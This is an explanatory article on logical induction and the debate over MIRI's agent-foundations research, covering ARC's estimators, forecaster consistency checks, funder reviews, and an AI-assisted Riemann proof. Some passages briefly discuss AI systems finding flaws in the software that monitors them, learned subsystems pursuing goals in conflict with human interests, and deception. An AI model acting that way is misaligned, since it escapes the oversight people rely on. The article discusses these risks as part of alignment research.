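Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to formalise how mathematicians make reasonable guesses without a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) began with the common rule of thumb that two quantities can be treated as independent if nothing is known about how they are related, so the average of their product is estimated as the product of their averages.

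Their main example is the twin prime conjecture. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N, and infinitely many in all. This estimate can be revised when dependencies are found. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. The same independence assumption also predicts infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is prime, but that prediction must be dropped because one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

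A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that does this reliably. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, but a heuristic estimator must always give a number, even if it has no arguments yet. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that it should have:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
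- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- It respects proofs, so given a proof that a quantity is not negative, it never gives a negative estimate.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments does not change it either.
- It treats quantities as independent unless an argument connects them.

They knew of no estimator that had all six. A small circuit shows the difficulty. Its three inputs are random bits, and its output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is 1. An estimator that treats every gate as independent gives each of those two gates a 3/8 chance of being 1, so its estimate for the output is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47 per cent. The true figure is 25 per cent, since the output is 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs. The estimate is wrong because the two gates share an input, which makes them correlated.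 An estimator could track such correlations, but the best general method that Christiano and colleagues had found for this sometimes returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

This approach would avoid the wait for convergence, since the estimator is meant to produce a sensible answer as soon as it receives an argument. Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would not raise its price for the twin prime conjecture just because it was given the argument above. It would give weight to arguments of that kind only after they had made good predictions elsewhere. The researchers thought that theories like logical induction might help set standards for heuristic estimators, but were not good heuristic estimators themselves.

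The 2022 paper poses a problem without solving it. It gives no error bound, and it allows a valid argument to make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the first estimate of their sum is 0. If A is 1 and B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a proof that A is 1 makes the estimate worse by raising it to 1. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

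### Competing with random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the problem of estimating a neural network's average output over random inputs. This is a case of logical uncertainty, since the network's weights already determine the answer. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. By 2025 ARC had a measurable goal, which was to do at least as well as this method in the same computing time. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that an estimator can do so by reasoning from the network's structure, provided that it has a short explanation of that structure.

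The potential gain is greatest for rare events. Suppose a harmful output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each with about a million runs and multiply the results. ARC wants to use such estimates to train AI systems to avoid rare but catastrophic behaviour.

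ARC requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined but which roughly means deductive. For example, the estimator might have a rough argument that the average output of a network with n input bits is 0. If it then checks 100 inputs and the output is 1 each time, it should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, because nothing it knows about the network's structure connects those inputs to the rest. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. Logical inductors learn from such runs of cases, so ARC is deliberately leaving out the inductive learning that was the main subject of the 2016 paper.

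In 2025 ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several problems with random inputs, including estimating the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proved a result for simple neural networks with random weights. Its algorithm keeps a statistical summary of the values in each layer, starting with averages, variances and correlations, and works out how the next layer changes the summary, without running any inputs through the network. More detailed summaries give smaller errors but take longer to compute.

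For a network with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to bring the average squared error down to about ε². The new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions (the formulas applied to each unit's value) and a target error that shrinks fast enough as n grows. The result is also asymptotic, so the advantage is guaranteed only for sufficiently wide networks. But Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on networks of ordinary size, with four hidden layers of 256 units and a standard non-polynomial activation function. It beat sampling with amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

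That is the kind of evidence nostalgebraist found missing from logical induction, but for a much narrower task. The error bound holds on average over random networks, and the algorithm estimates one kind of number instead of judging arbitrary statements. Training also gives a network structure that random weights lack, and the 2026 algorithm cannot use an explanation of that structure. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's account of the result, says that the methods must handle trained networks to be of practical use. ARC is working on that extension and has also launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

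## The gap between logical induction and deep learning

Logical induction is a theory about markets, whereas modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large formulas with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that gradient descent sets during training. A neural network has no list of traders, no deductive process and no step that searches for prices at which traders cannot gain. A theorem about logical inductors therefore implies nothing about a trained network without a proof that the network meets the theorem's conditions.

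### What a bridging result would have to show

The logical induction criterion restricts only the prices, not the process that produces them, so a neural network would not have to contain a market to satisfy it. Someone could ask a network for the probability of each mathematical statement, treat the answers as prices, and try to prove that no efficiently computable trader could exploit them.

A network that always gives the same answer to the same question can't be a logical inductor. Its prices never change, and Diffractor proved that a trader can exploit any market with constant prices. The network would have to keep learning forever or keep spending more time on each question.

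Even then, the proof would reveal little about the network in use, because people will only ever ask it finitely many questions, and a logical inductor's answers can be nonsense for any finite number of questions at the start. A useful bridging result would need to give a numerical bound, for example that no trader from a specified set can win more than $10 over the network's first million answers. Defensive forecasting has guarantees of this kind, but only because the forecaster chooses each price by a rule designed to secure them, and ordinary training has no such rule.

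Another limitation, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, is that the theory places no upper bounds on what a reasoner can do. The theorems list things that a logical inductor eventually gets right, but someone worried about safety also wants to know what a system cannot do, such as find a flaw in the software that monitors it. The same survey says that a working predictive theory would speed up AI research in general, because researchers could skip any machine learning experiment whose outcome the theory already predicted.

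Garrabrant and colleagues had a more modest use in mind, expecting that logical inductors could already replace the logically omniscient reasoners in game theory, economics and theoretical models of AI. This use swaps one idealised reasoner for another, so it doesn't require connecting logical induction to real systems.

### Dewey's doubts about complete theories

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given MIRI a grant despite strong reservations about its research. In 2017 he published his own assessment of HRAD. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some plausible design mistakes in advanced AI would be catastrophic, but he doubted that HRAD would help prevent those mistakes.

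Dewey described the aim of HRAD as a complete axiomatic description of some aspect of reasoning, with axioms chosen because they or their consequences are desirable. Logical induction fits this well, since many good properties follow from its single criterion. But Dewey had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one.

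The closest precedents Dewey knew of were Solomonoff induction and AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Neither seemed applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought that work on logical uncertainty might inspire people in the same way, but considered this a much weaker argument than MIRI's. He also acknowledged that the lack of precedents might only mean that too few people had tried.

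Dewey also worried that engineers would have to approximate any such theory, and that the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. He had not gathered evidence for this, but logical induction illustrates the problem. Suppose an engineer saves time by rounding every price to the nearest cent. A block of six unpredictable digits of π has a million possible values, so a share in each is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent, and all of these prices round to zero. A trader can take a share in every value for free, and one of the shares will pay $1. The trader can exploit the market by repeating this with new blocks.

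The rounded market therefore fails the logical induction criterion, so none of the theorems derived from the criterion applies to it. Yet rounding changed each price by at most half a cent, which few users would mind. The engineer would need a different theory to show which good properties the rounded market keeps.

Dewey also wrote that one might be able to describe a network that learns to predict its inputs as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that the concepts might be too different for the description to show how the network works or might fail. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) proposes a link of this kind for language models. Language models and Solomonoff induction at least share the task of predicting the next symbol in a sequence. A similar link to logical induction would also require counterparts for the deductive process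 and the traders.

### What his percentages measure

Dewey gave three rough credences:

| Credence | What it is a credence in |
|---|---|
| About 25% | HRAD will apply to early advanced AI systems |
| About 20% | A mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI by the time advanced AI becomes possible, if they did little other alignment research |
| About 10% | A mature HRAD would significantly help, given the other alignment research that people will do |

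The drop from 25 to 20 per cent reflects how few AI researchers supported HRAD. The last two figures are conditional on HRAD reaching maturity, so they exclude the chance that MIRI would never finish the theory. Dewey regarded 10 per cent as the figure that mattered for decisions.

The drop from 20 to 10 per cent comes from Dewey's view, held with about 75 per cent confidence, that other research was more promising. He mainly meant training AI systems to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, an idea he took largely from Paul Christiano. If people endorse every kind of step a system takes, it can reach a very harmful decision only through a chain of endorsed steps. Such a system could also learn to consult people when unsure, and it would not have to imitate human judgement perfectly. The approach also suited the methods AI researchers already used.

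He also gave reasons for doubt. Learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to make safe in a system far more capable than people, and researchers had done very little work on the question. Parts of HRAD, including logical uncertainty, might also be necessary for the alternative to work, though he thought this unlikely.

### Theory as a guide to design

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director and an author of the 2016 paper, replied to Dewey online. He agreed that AIXI had limited influence, partly, he thought, because it combined ideas the field already used, such as complexity penalties and tree search, and so added little for people who knew them. He preferred to compare HRAD to the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Bayesian justifications are useful in machine learning, and he expected a good formal model of reasoning under logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

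A standard example shows what a Bayesian justification does. Engineers often choose a model's weights by minimising

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights.

The second term discourages large weights. Suppose the noise in the data follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that before seeing the data one expects each weight to follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ. The weights that minimise the formula are then the most probable ones given the data if λ = σ²/τ². If σ is 1 and τ is 0.5, for example, λ should be 4. Computing the probability of every possible set of weights would be infeasible for a large network, and the engineer doesn't try to, but the theory still explains why the penalty helps and why noisier data call for a larger one.

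Soares's comparison answers the complaint that nobody can run LIA, because a theory can guide a design without being part of it. It is a weaker answer to Dewey's point about precedents. The Bayesian formula concerns errors and weights, which the engineer already has. Soares named no machine learning technique that logical induction explained or improved, although the theory was then less than a year old.

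Soares also denied that MIRI studied logical uncertainty to prevent one specific failure. He thought developers who understood how a system handled it could better direct the system's reasoning at the right problems, and that this understanding would be hard to improvise late in a project. He compared early design mistakes to a decision about the C programming language in the early 1970s. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length, and programs still have security holes as a result.

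Dewey asked for one or two examples of failures that an HRAD topic would address. Soares replied that problems rarely matched failures in a simple way, and that a better basic understanding should help with many failures at once, including deception and unstable goals. This position is coherent but hard to test, because an outsider cannot check whether progress on logical uncertainty has made a particular failure less likely.

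### Reasoning that designers do not understand

Jessica Taylor, another author of the 2016 paper, explained MIRI's concern in more detail by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning in an AI system. Top-level reasoning uses algorithms that the system's designers understand. Those algorithms produce subsystem reasoning, which the designers do not understand by default. In the Go program AlphaGo, the top level consists of tree search, self-play and gradient descent. The subsystem reasoning is whatever the trained network does to suggest a move.

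As Taylor stated the concern, the first AI systems able to change the course of history will be good at predicting consequences and planning. If AI develops as usual, this ability will arise in subsystems. Planning that arises there will probably come with a more or less random goal, so these systems' goals will conflict with human interests. HRAD was meant to find a simple core of good reasoning that designers could place at the top level, where they would understand it. They would still have to give it the right goal.

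The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted the post, was most sceptical of the first step. He expected early powerful systems to plan well only within certain domains, as AlphaGo does. Taylor thought the second step might be wrong too. The rules of Go determine who wins from any position if both sides play perfectly, but no computer can work this out, so AlphaGo has to play under logical uncertainty. Its tree search deals with this by exploring some of the possible continuations. Taylor observed that such algorithms handled part of the problem without a full theory, that this had caused no trouble so far, and that later algorithms might handle more of it the same way. She also conceded that MIRI's choice of topics rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

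Logical induction may have the same problem. One of Taylor's examples is Solomonoff induction, which has a simple top level that selects the hypotheses that predict best. Some hypotheses are programs that contain reasoners with their own goals, and she expected these to dominate if the method had enough computing power. LIA also has a simple top level, the rules for combining traders and setting prices, and its traders include every program that meets a time limit. Someone might understand these rules completely without knowing how the richest traders reason.

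In the discussion of Taylor's post, Soares clarified MIRI's claim. He expected that people could build highly capable systems without understanding them, and that these systems would be much harder to align. He would have been less worried if he had thought that designers had to understand good reasoning to build such systems.

### Four arguments for the research

By 2022 the two sides had still not agreed on what HRAD was supposed to achieve. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the published and informal arguments into four:

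| Argument | What it claims | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | The research clarifies some matters relevant to safety | It might also speed up the development of dangerous AI |
| Deconfusion | People cannot align AI while they are confused about what reasoning and agency are | Other research reduces confusion too, and an inexact theory is too far removed from real systems |
| Precise specification | An exact theory would let people build at least one advanced system that they understand | No such theory exists, or it would not help |
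| Prediction | An exact theory would let people predict roughly how any advanced system will act | The same as for precise specification |

Of the last two arguments, the one about precise specification requires only one system that people understand and can build from the theory, while the one about prediction requires a theory that works for every system, including neural networks whose internal reasoning nobody can follow.

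The lack of a connection between logical induction and neural networks damages the prediction argument most. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made that argument, although some critics, possibly including Dewey, had written as if MIRI relied on it. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, made it explicitly. Precise specification doesn't need such a connection, because the developers would build a different kind of AI. But they would need a design efficient enough to run, which logical induction doesn't provide, and they would have to finish before someone else built advanced AI out of neural networks.

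Neither problem rules out deconfusion, since people can learn something about reasoning from a theory they never apply. MIRI's staff used this argument most, and compared aligning AI without such understanding to aiming a rocket at the Moon without calculus. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to support several further layers of theory or engineering. Logical induction is precise enough for mathematicians to prove further theorems from it, but its exact results concern the limit, and engineers work with finite times.

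Supporters of the deconfusion argument also held that HRAD should be the top priority, not just that it was useful. According to Rice and Manheim, this position requires that safety research on machine learning be unlikely to succeed. Dewey directly challenged that premise by placing 75 per cent confidence in other approaches. The dispute therefore depended as much on the prospects of other research as on the merits of logical induction.

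### Betting against language models

Researchers have since tested neural networks with a method that resembles a small part of logical induction. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the probabilities of related events and calculated how much money a trader could make from contradictions in their answers. They wanted to judge forecasts without waiting years for the outcomes.

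They used ten checks. The simplest is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Another compares the answers to two wordings of the same question. A third checks that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both P and Q.

The score for a contradiction is the profit that a trader can guarantee. Suppose a model gives "the candidate wins" 50 per cent and "the candidate does not win" 60 per cent. Paleka and colleagues treated these numbers as prices in a type of market where a trader who moves the price of a true statement from p to q earns log q − log p dollars. The trader's best plan is to move the two prices to about 45 and 55 cents, which earns about 1 cent whatever happens. For forecasts a and b of a statement and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

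−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The trader's guaranteed profit is zero when a and b add up to 1. Forecasts of 89 and 1 per cent fall 10 points short of 100 and earn the trader nearly 6 cents. Two forecasts with the same total but further from 0 and 100 per cent would earn less, because the formula is more sensitive near those extremes. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the guaranteed profit was at least 1 cent.

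They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles. All concerned events after the models' training data ended and had known answers by September 2024. They built 5,000 groups of related questions from these, 500 for each check, and tested eight models on them, with and without step-by-step reasoning. To save money, they gave the most expensive model, OpenAI's o1-preview, only 50 groups per check.

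The table shows how often o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed four of the checks, and the correlation across models between inconsistency and forecasting error. Forecasting error here is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

| Check | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation with error, forecasting sites | Correlation with error, news |
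|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Statement and consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional probability | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

With all ten checks combined, the correlation was 0.62 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for those from the news. This is partly because better models do better at both tasks. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their forecasting errors at 0.55 and 0.38, which is not much lower. The failure rates are for models from 2024 and do not show how often the much stronger systems of late 2026 fail.

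The result most relevant to logical induction came from an attempt to repair the forecasts. For each question, a program asked GPT-4o-mini about related questions, found the trader's most profitable adjustment and returned the adjusted forecast. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster can pass three of the ten checks, including the one for negation, by always answering 50 per cent.

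This agrees with the theory. The traders a logical inductor resists include those that profit from patterns in which statements turn out true. A forecaster that resists only a few traders, all looking for contradictions, needn't learn anything about the world. The test also measures contradictions in one set of answers, while the logical induction criterion concerns traders' profits over the long run.

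Paleka and colleagues extended earlier consistency checks by Lukas Fluri and others, based their market on the work of the economist Robin Hanson, and cited the philosophical literature on Dutch books. They did not draw on logical induction, and their paper does not cite "Logical Induction". The two approaches are similar because the logical induction criterion is also a modified Dutch book argument.

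### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The opening of "Logical Induction" mentions the Riemann hypothesis as a conjecture with plenty of evidence and no proof. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. He released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

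The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent.

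Published accounts of the discovery describe a mathematician working with a language model, and they do not mention a market of traders or anything else from logical induction. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to settle the hypothesis when asked, but produced a smaller new result. Anthropic does not publish everything about how it trains Claude, so a distant influence from logical induction is possible, but there is no sign of one.

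Logical induction could not have been a practical route to the proof. The released version of the proof has about 17 million lines of code, so it has at least that many characters. A deductive process that listed Lean proofs by length would not reach this proof before market day 17,000,000, and the theory gives no reason to expect a high price for the Riemann hypothesis on any particular day before then.

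This is strong evidence that people can build systems with outstanding mathematical ability without a theory of logical uncertainty. To find a long proof, Alpöge and Claude had to judge which unproved claims were likely to be true and which approaches were worth pursuing. LIA has no procedure for choosing what to think about. Claude's share of that judgement was what Taylor calls subsystem reasoning, which gradient descent produced without Claude's designers writing it down as an algorithm.

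Soares said in 2017 that he expected capable systems to arrive without such understanding, so the proof does not refute him. He claimed that they would be hard to align, and a correct proof is poor evidence about that either way. People can accept the theorem without trusting Claude's judgement or motives, because the checkers would have rejected a false proof from any source. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a related reaction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He thought that the methods should make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, and he feared that this includes making better AI. It is much harder to test whether a powerful system will pursue the goals its designers intended.

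The case also bears on Dewey's preferred alternative, in which people approve the way a system reasons. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that, according to Alpöge, the written proof took up more than 250,000 pages. No one could read and endorse every step in a reasonable time. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein began writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

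Mathematicians could accept the proof before they understood it because Lean could check it. An AI system's plan for running a company or designing its successor has no equivalent check, so people would have to judge reasoning they can neither prove correct nor fully follow. MIRI hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help them do this. The success of neural networks in mathematics does not show that judging such reasoning is easy, but logical induction has not yet produced a test of it that anyone could apply to Claude.

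## How outside reviewers and funders judged the work

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It had found MIRI's research hard to judge because little of it fit an established academic field, so it asked MIRI for its five most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and had experts review them. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction, and most of the reviewers never saw it.

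### The reviews of 2016

Three of the five results were papers or drafts about logical uncertainty: "Inductive Coherence", "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", and Kosoy's unfinished "Optimal Predictors". A fourth paper described a theorem prover that can reason about its own proofs. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each paper. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result was logical induction. MIRI asked to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

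"Inductive Coherence" gives a program that revises its probabilities in stages while respecting known logical relations. For example, if two claims are known to exclude each other, their probabilities add up to at most 1 even before anyone knows whether either is true. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one outside reviewer pointed out that the program's running time is double-exponential in the stage number. If stage n took exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, stage 10 would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps.

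The same reviewer suspected that no program could determine how close an early probability was to its final value, so someone who had to act soon would not know whether to rely on it. They also doubted that the final probabilities of claims the axioms cannot settle would be useful. Both objections apply to logical induction too, because there is no computable bound on how long its prices take to get close to their final values, and its final prices for unsettled statements can be almost anything. The reviewer had skimmed two or three other MIRI papers and had a similar reaction: "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was still enthusiastic about the general area.

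One of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the paper had much to do with safety, because a system may be safe despite missing a pattern if it reports its uncertainty. Even a system that meets the paper's standard may assign full confidence to a false claim until its computing time runs out. The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a popular way of training AI systems through rewards. Q-learning tends to overestimate how much reward an action will bring because it relies on the highest of several noisy estimates, which is often high by luck. Researchers had found a correction that improved the performance of real systems.

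"Asymptotic Convergence" is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. If the nth answer took 2ⁿ days to arrive, a forecaster would have only 19 answers after a million days. The paper shows that no method can always keep up with the best of a given set of forecasters. But if one of them always makes the best possible prediction from the answers so far, the paper's algorithm eventually matches that forecaster's predictions.

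The outside reviewers were harsher about this paper. One found gaps in the main proof but expected that someone could repair them with considerable effort. The same reviewer called it "intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when studying a problem caused by a lack of it. The other wrote that any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two", because the paper shows only that the algorithm finishes in finite time, with no regard for efficiency. An adviser also thought the paper achieved little, but considered logical uncertainty worthwhile for someone to study.

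### MIRI's reply and the first grant

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with nearly all of the "day or two" review. He answered the complaint about exponential running times by saying that "we're not looking for practical algorithms". The existing ideals of inductive reasoning were uncomputable, so he took "doubly exponential" to mean mainly "computable", and he considered that progress.

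He did defend "Asymptotic Convergence" on one point. A reviewer had asked why the paper did not use the standard method of giving more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper gives an example in which this method fails. Suppose predictions come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, one coin toss decides every answer in a batch, and the answers arrive only when the batch is over. The best forecast is always 50 per cent. But if the batch of 1,000 comes up all 1s, a forecaster who always says 1 has a total squared error of at most 111, compared with about 278 for one who always says 50 per cent. The standard method therefore gives more weight to the wrong forecaster for the next 10,000 predictions. Jessica Taylor responded to the gaps in the proof by publishing clarifications of the disputed steps.

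Soares thought neither paper was compelling alone. "Inductive Coherence" shows how to respect logical relations between claims, and "Asymptotic Convergence" shows how to learn from statistical patterns, such as the frequencies of the digits of π. MIRI had been surprised that the simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. Before the reviews began, Soares had put the chance of a good outside review at 20 per cent for "Inductive Coherence" and 8 per cent for "Asymptotic Convergence". The low scores therefore did not surprise him, but he had not expected anyone to question a proof.

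In Open Philanthropy's summary, the reviewers found the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The main exception was the paper on the theorem prover, whose outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. Open Philanthropy's advisers generally did not think solving the problems in the agent foundations agenda would be crucial to reducing risks from AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

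Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant and gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, despite what it called strong reservations about the research. It thought its assessment might be wrong, because few people were clearly qualified to make one and the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, Christiano, was also the most optimistic. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining why advanced AI might not share human values, and to compensate staff for the time they spent on the review. MIRI had recently added a second agenda, closer to machine learning, that might turn out better. Open Philanthropy warned that it would probably stop renewing its support within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

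MIRI announced the grant on 6 September 2016, six days before it released the logical induction paper. In the announcement, MIRI (2016) said the reviews were generally negative and their criticisms reasonable. But it was more confident than the reviewers that the two papers were steps in the right direction, because it already had the result they led to.

### A bet on the next review

Logical induction did not immediately bring in more money. MIRI opened its annual fundraiser four days after releasing the paper and presented the result as a major recent development. By the end of October, 251 donors had given $589,248, about $160,000 short of the basic target. Donations in the following weeks made up the difference.

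Gregory Lewis, commenting on the fundraising post, found the Open Philanthropy review worrying. He could accept MIRI's unusual approach, since a variety of approaches seemed desirable, but he was more concerned about the quality of the research. Soares answered that the reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to turn an idea into a proof, which had taken less than a week for "Asymptotic Convergence". He thought the difficult part was noticing that two natural approaches to logical uncertainty conflicted. He also said that MIRI had submitted a game theory paper more likely to impress academics, but Open Philanthropy had left it out because it did not meet other criteria for the review.

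Lewis was not persuaded. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent 100 hours on its agenda. If even they needed much more explanation, he wrote, MIRI would seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought poor research explained the reviews better than poor communication did. Soares accepted much of the blame for the poor communication and said cautious donors could reasonably wait for clearer results.

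The two also discussed why donations were low. Soares worried that donors were leaving it to Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, while Lewis suspected that the critical review had put them off. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably. The loser would donate the money to a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis lost, and Shulman chose MIRI. Lewis conceded that MIRI was doing better on a crucial problem than he had thought.

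### Mathematicians and philosophers

Some of the earliest academic discussion of logical induction took place on blogs. Yuan, who explained the paper to mathematicians, was excited by it and hoped it might clarify informal probabilistic arguments about conjectures. Lewis pointed out that Yuan was not a wholly independent judge, because he had been an unpaid intern at MIRI in 2013 and later tutored its staff.

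David Corfield, who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics, used the discussion to raise a puzzle that philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Scientists often become more confident in a new theory when they find that it explains something they already knew. Bayes' theorem seems to forbid this. If the evidence e is already certain, then Pr(e) and Pr(e given T) are both 1, and

Pr(T given e) = Pr(e given T) × Pr(T) / Pr(e) = Pr(T).

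Corfield's answer was that the scientist has learned a new logical fact, namely that the theory implies the evidence. He gave the example of someone who has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. The correct formula is

π(R + r)√((R − r)² + h²),

where R and r are the radii of the two circular ends and h is the height. The person is 50 per cent sure of their result. A friend then points out that with h set to zero it gives the right area for a flat ring, π(R² − r²). The person already knew the area of a ring, but not that the formula would produce it. If they had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test, their confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent.

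A theory of logical uncertainty ought to explain how a reasoner learns from old evidence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists as an open question whether logical inductors do this.

A short version of the 2016 paper passed peer review for the 2017 conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), a meeting for researchers in computer science, economics, logic and philosophy. It presents logical induction as a contribution to a long-standing problem in philosophy and logic, and compares it with epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. Many epistemic logicians add special symbols for "knows" or "believes" to their formal language. A logical inductor doesn't need them, because ordinary arithmetic can describe the program that sets its prices. The drawback, as Garrabrant and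 colleagues acknowledge, is that the way it changes its beliefs is "not very transparent".

Acceptance at TARK addressed part of Lewis's complaint, since he had asked whether MIRI would publish the result at a conference. It is weaker evidence about the details of the mathematics, because the short version omits the full proofs and refers readers to the 2016 paper for them. The referees also did not accept logical induction as a practical method, and the short version's conclusion repeats the drawbacks listed in the 2016 paper.

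### The grants of 2017 and 2019

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, the grant was two and a half times the annual rate of the first one and about half of what MIRI expected to spend. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for increasing its support so soon. First, it had made several other AI safety grants since 2016, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. Second, an unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

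The review mattered because Open Philanthropy had struggled to judge the technical quality of MIRI's research. Its announcement did not include the reviewer's reasons, so it is no evidence that the reviewer expected anyone to run the algorithm or use it to make an AI system safe. The review did not win over the other advisers, and Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of their opinions "still leaves us skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". However, it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, partly because the research was so different from other work on AI safety. A funder can believe this and still expect the research to fail. Dewey's published odds that it would help were also low. Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally make a grant of this size based on one such review, and that it also valued MIRI's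 thoughtfulness and history in the field.

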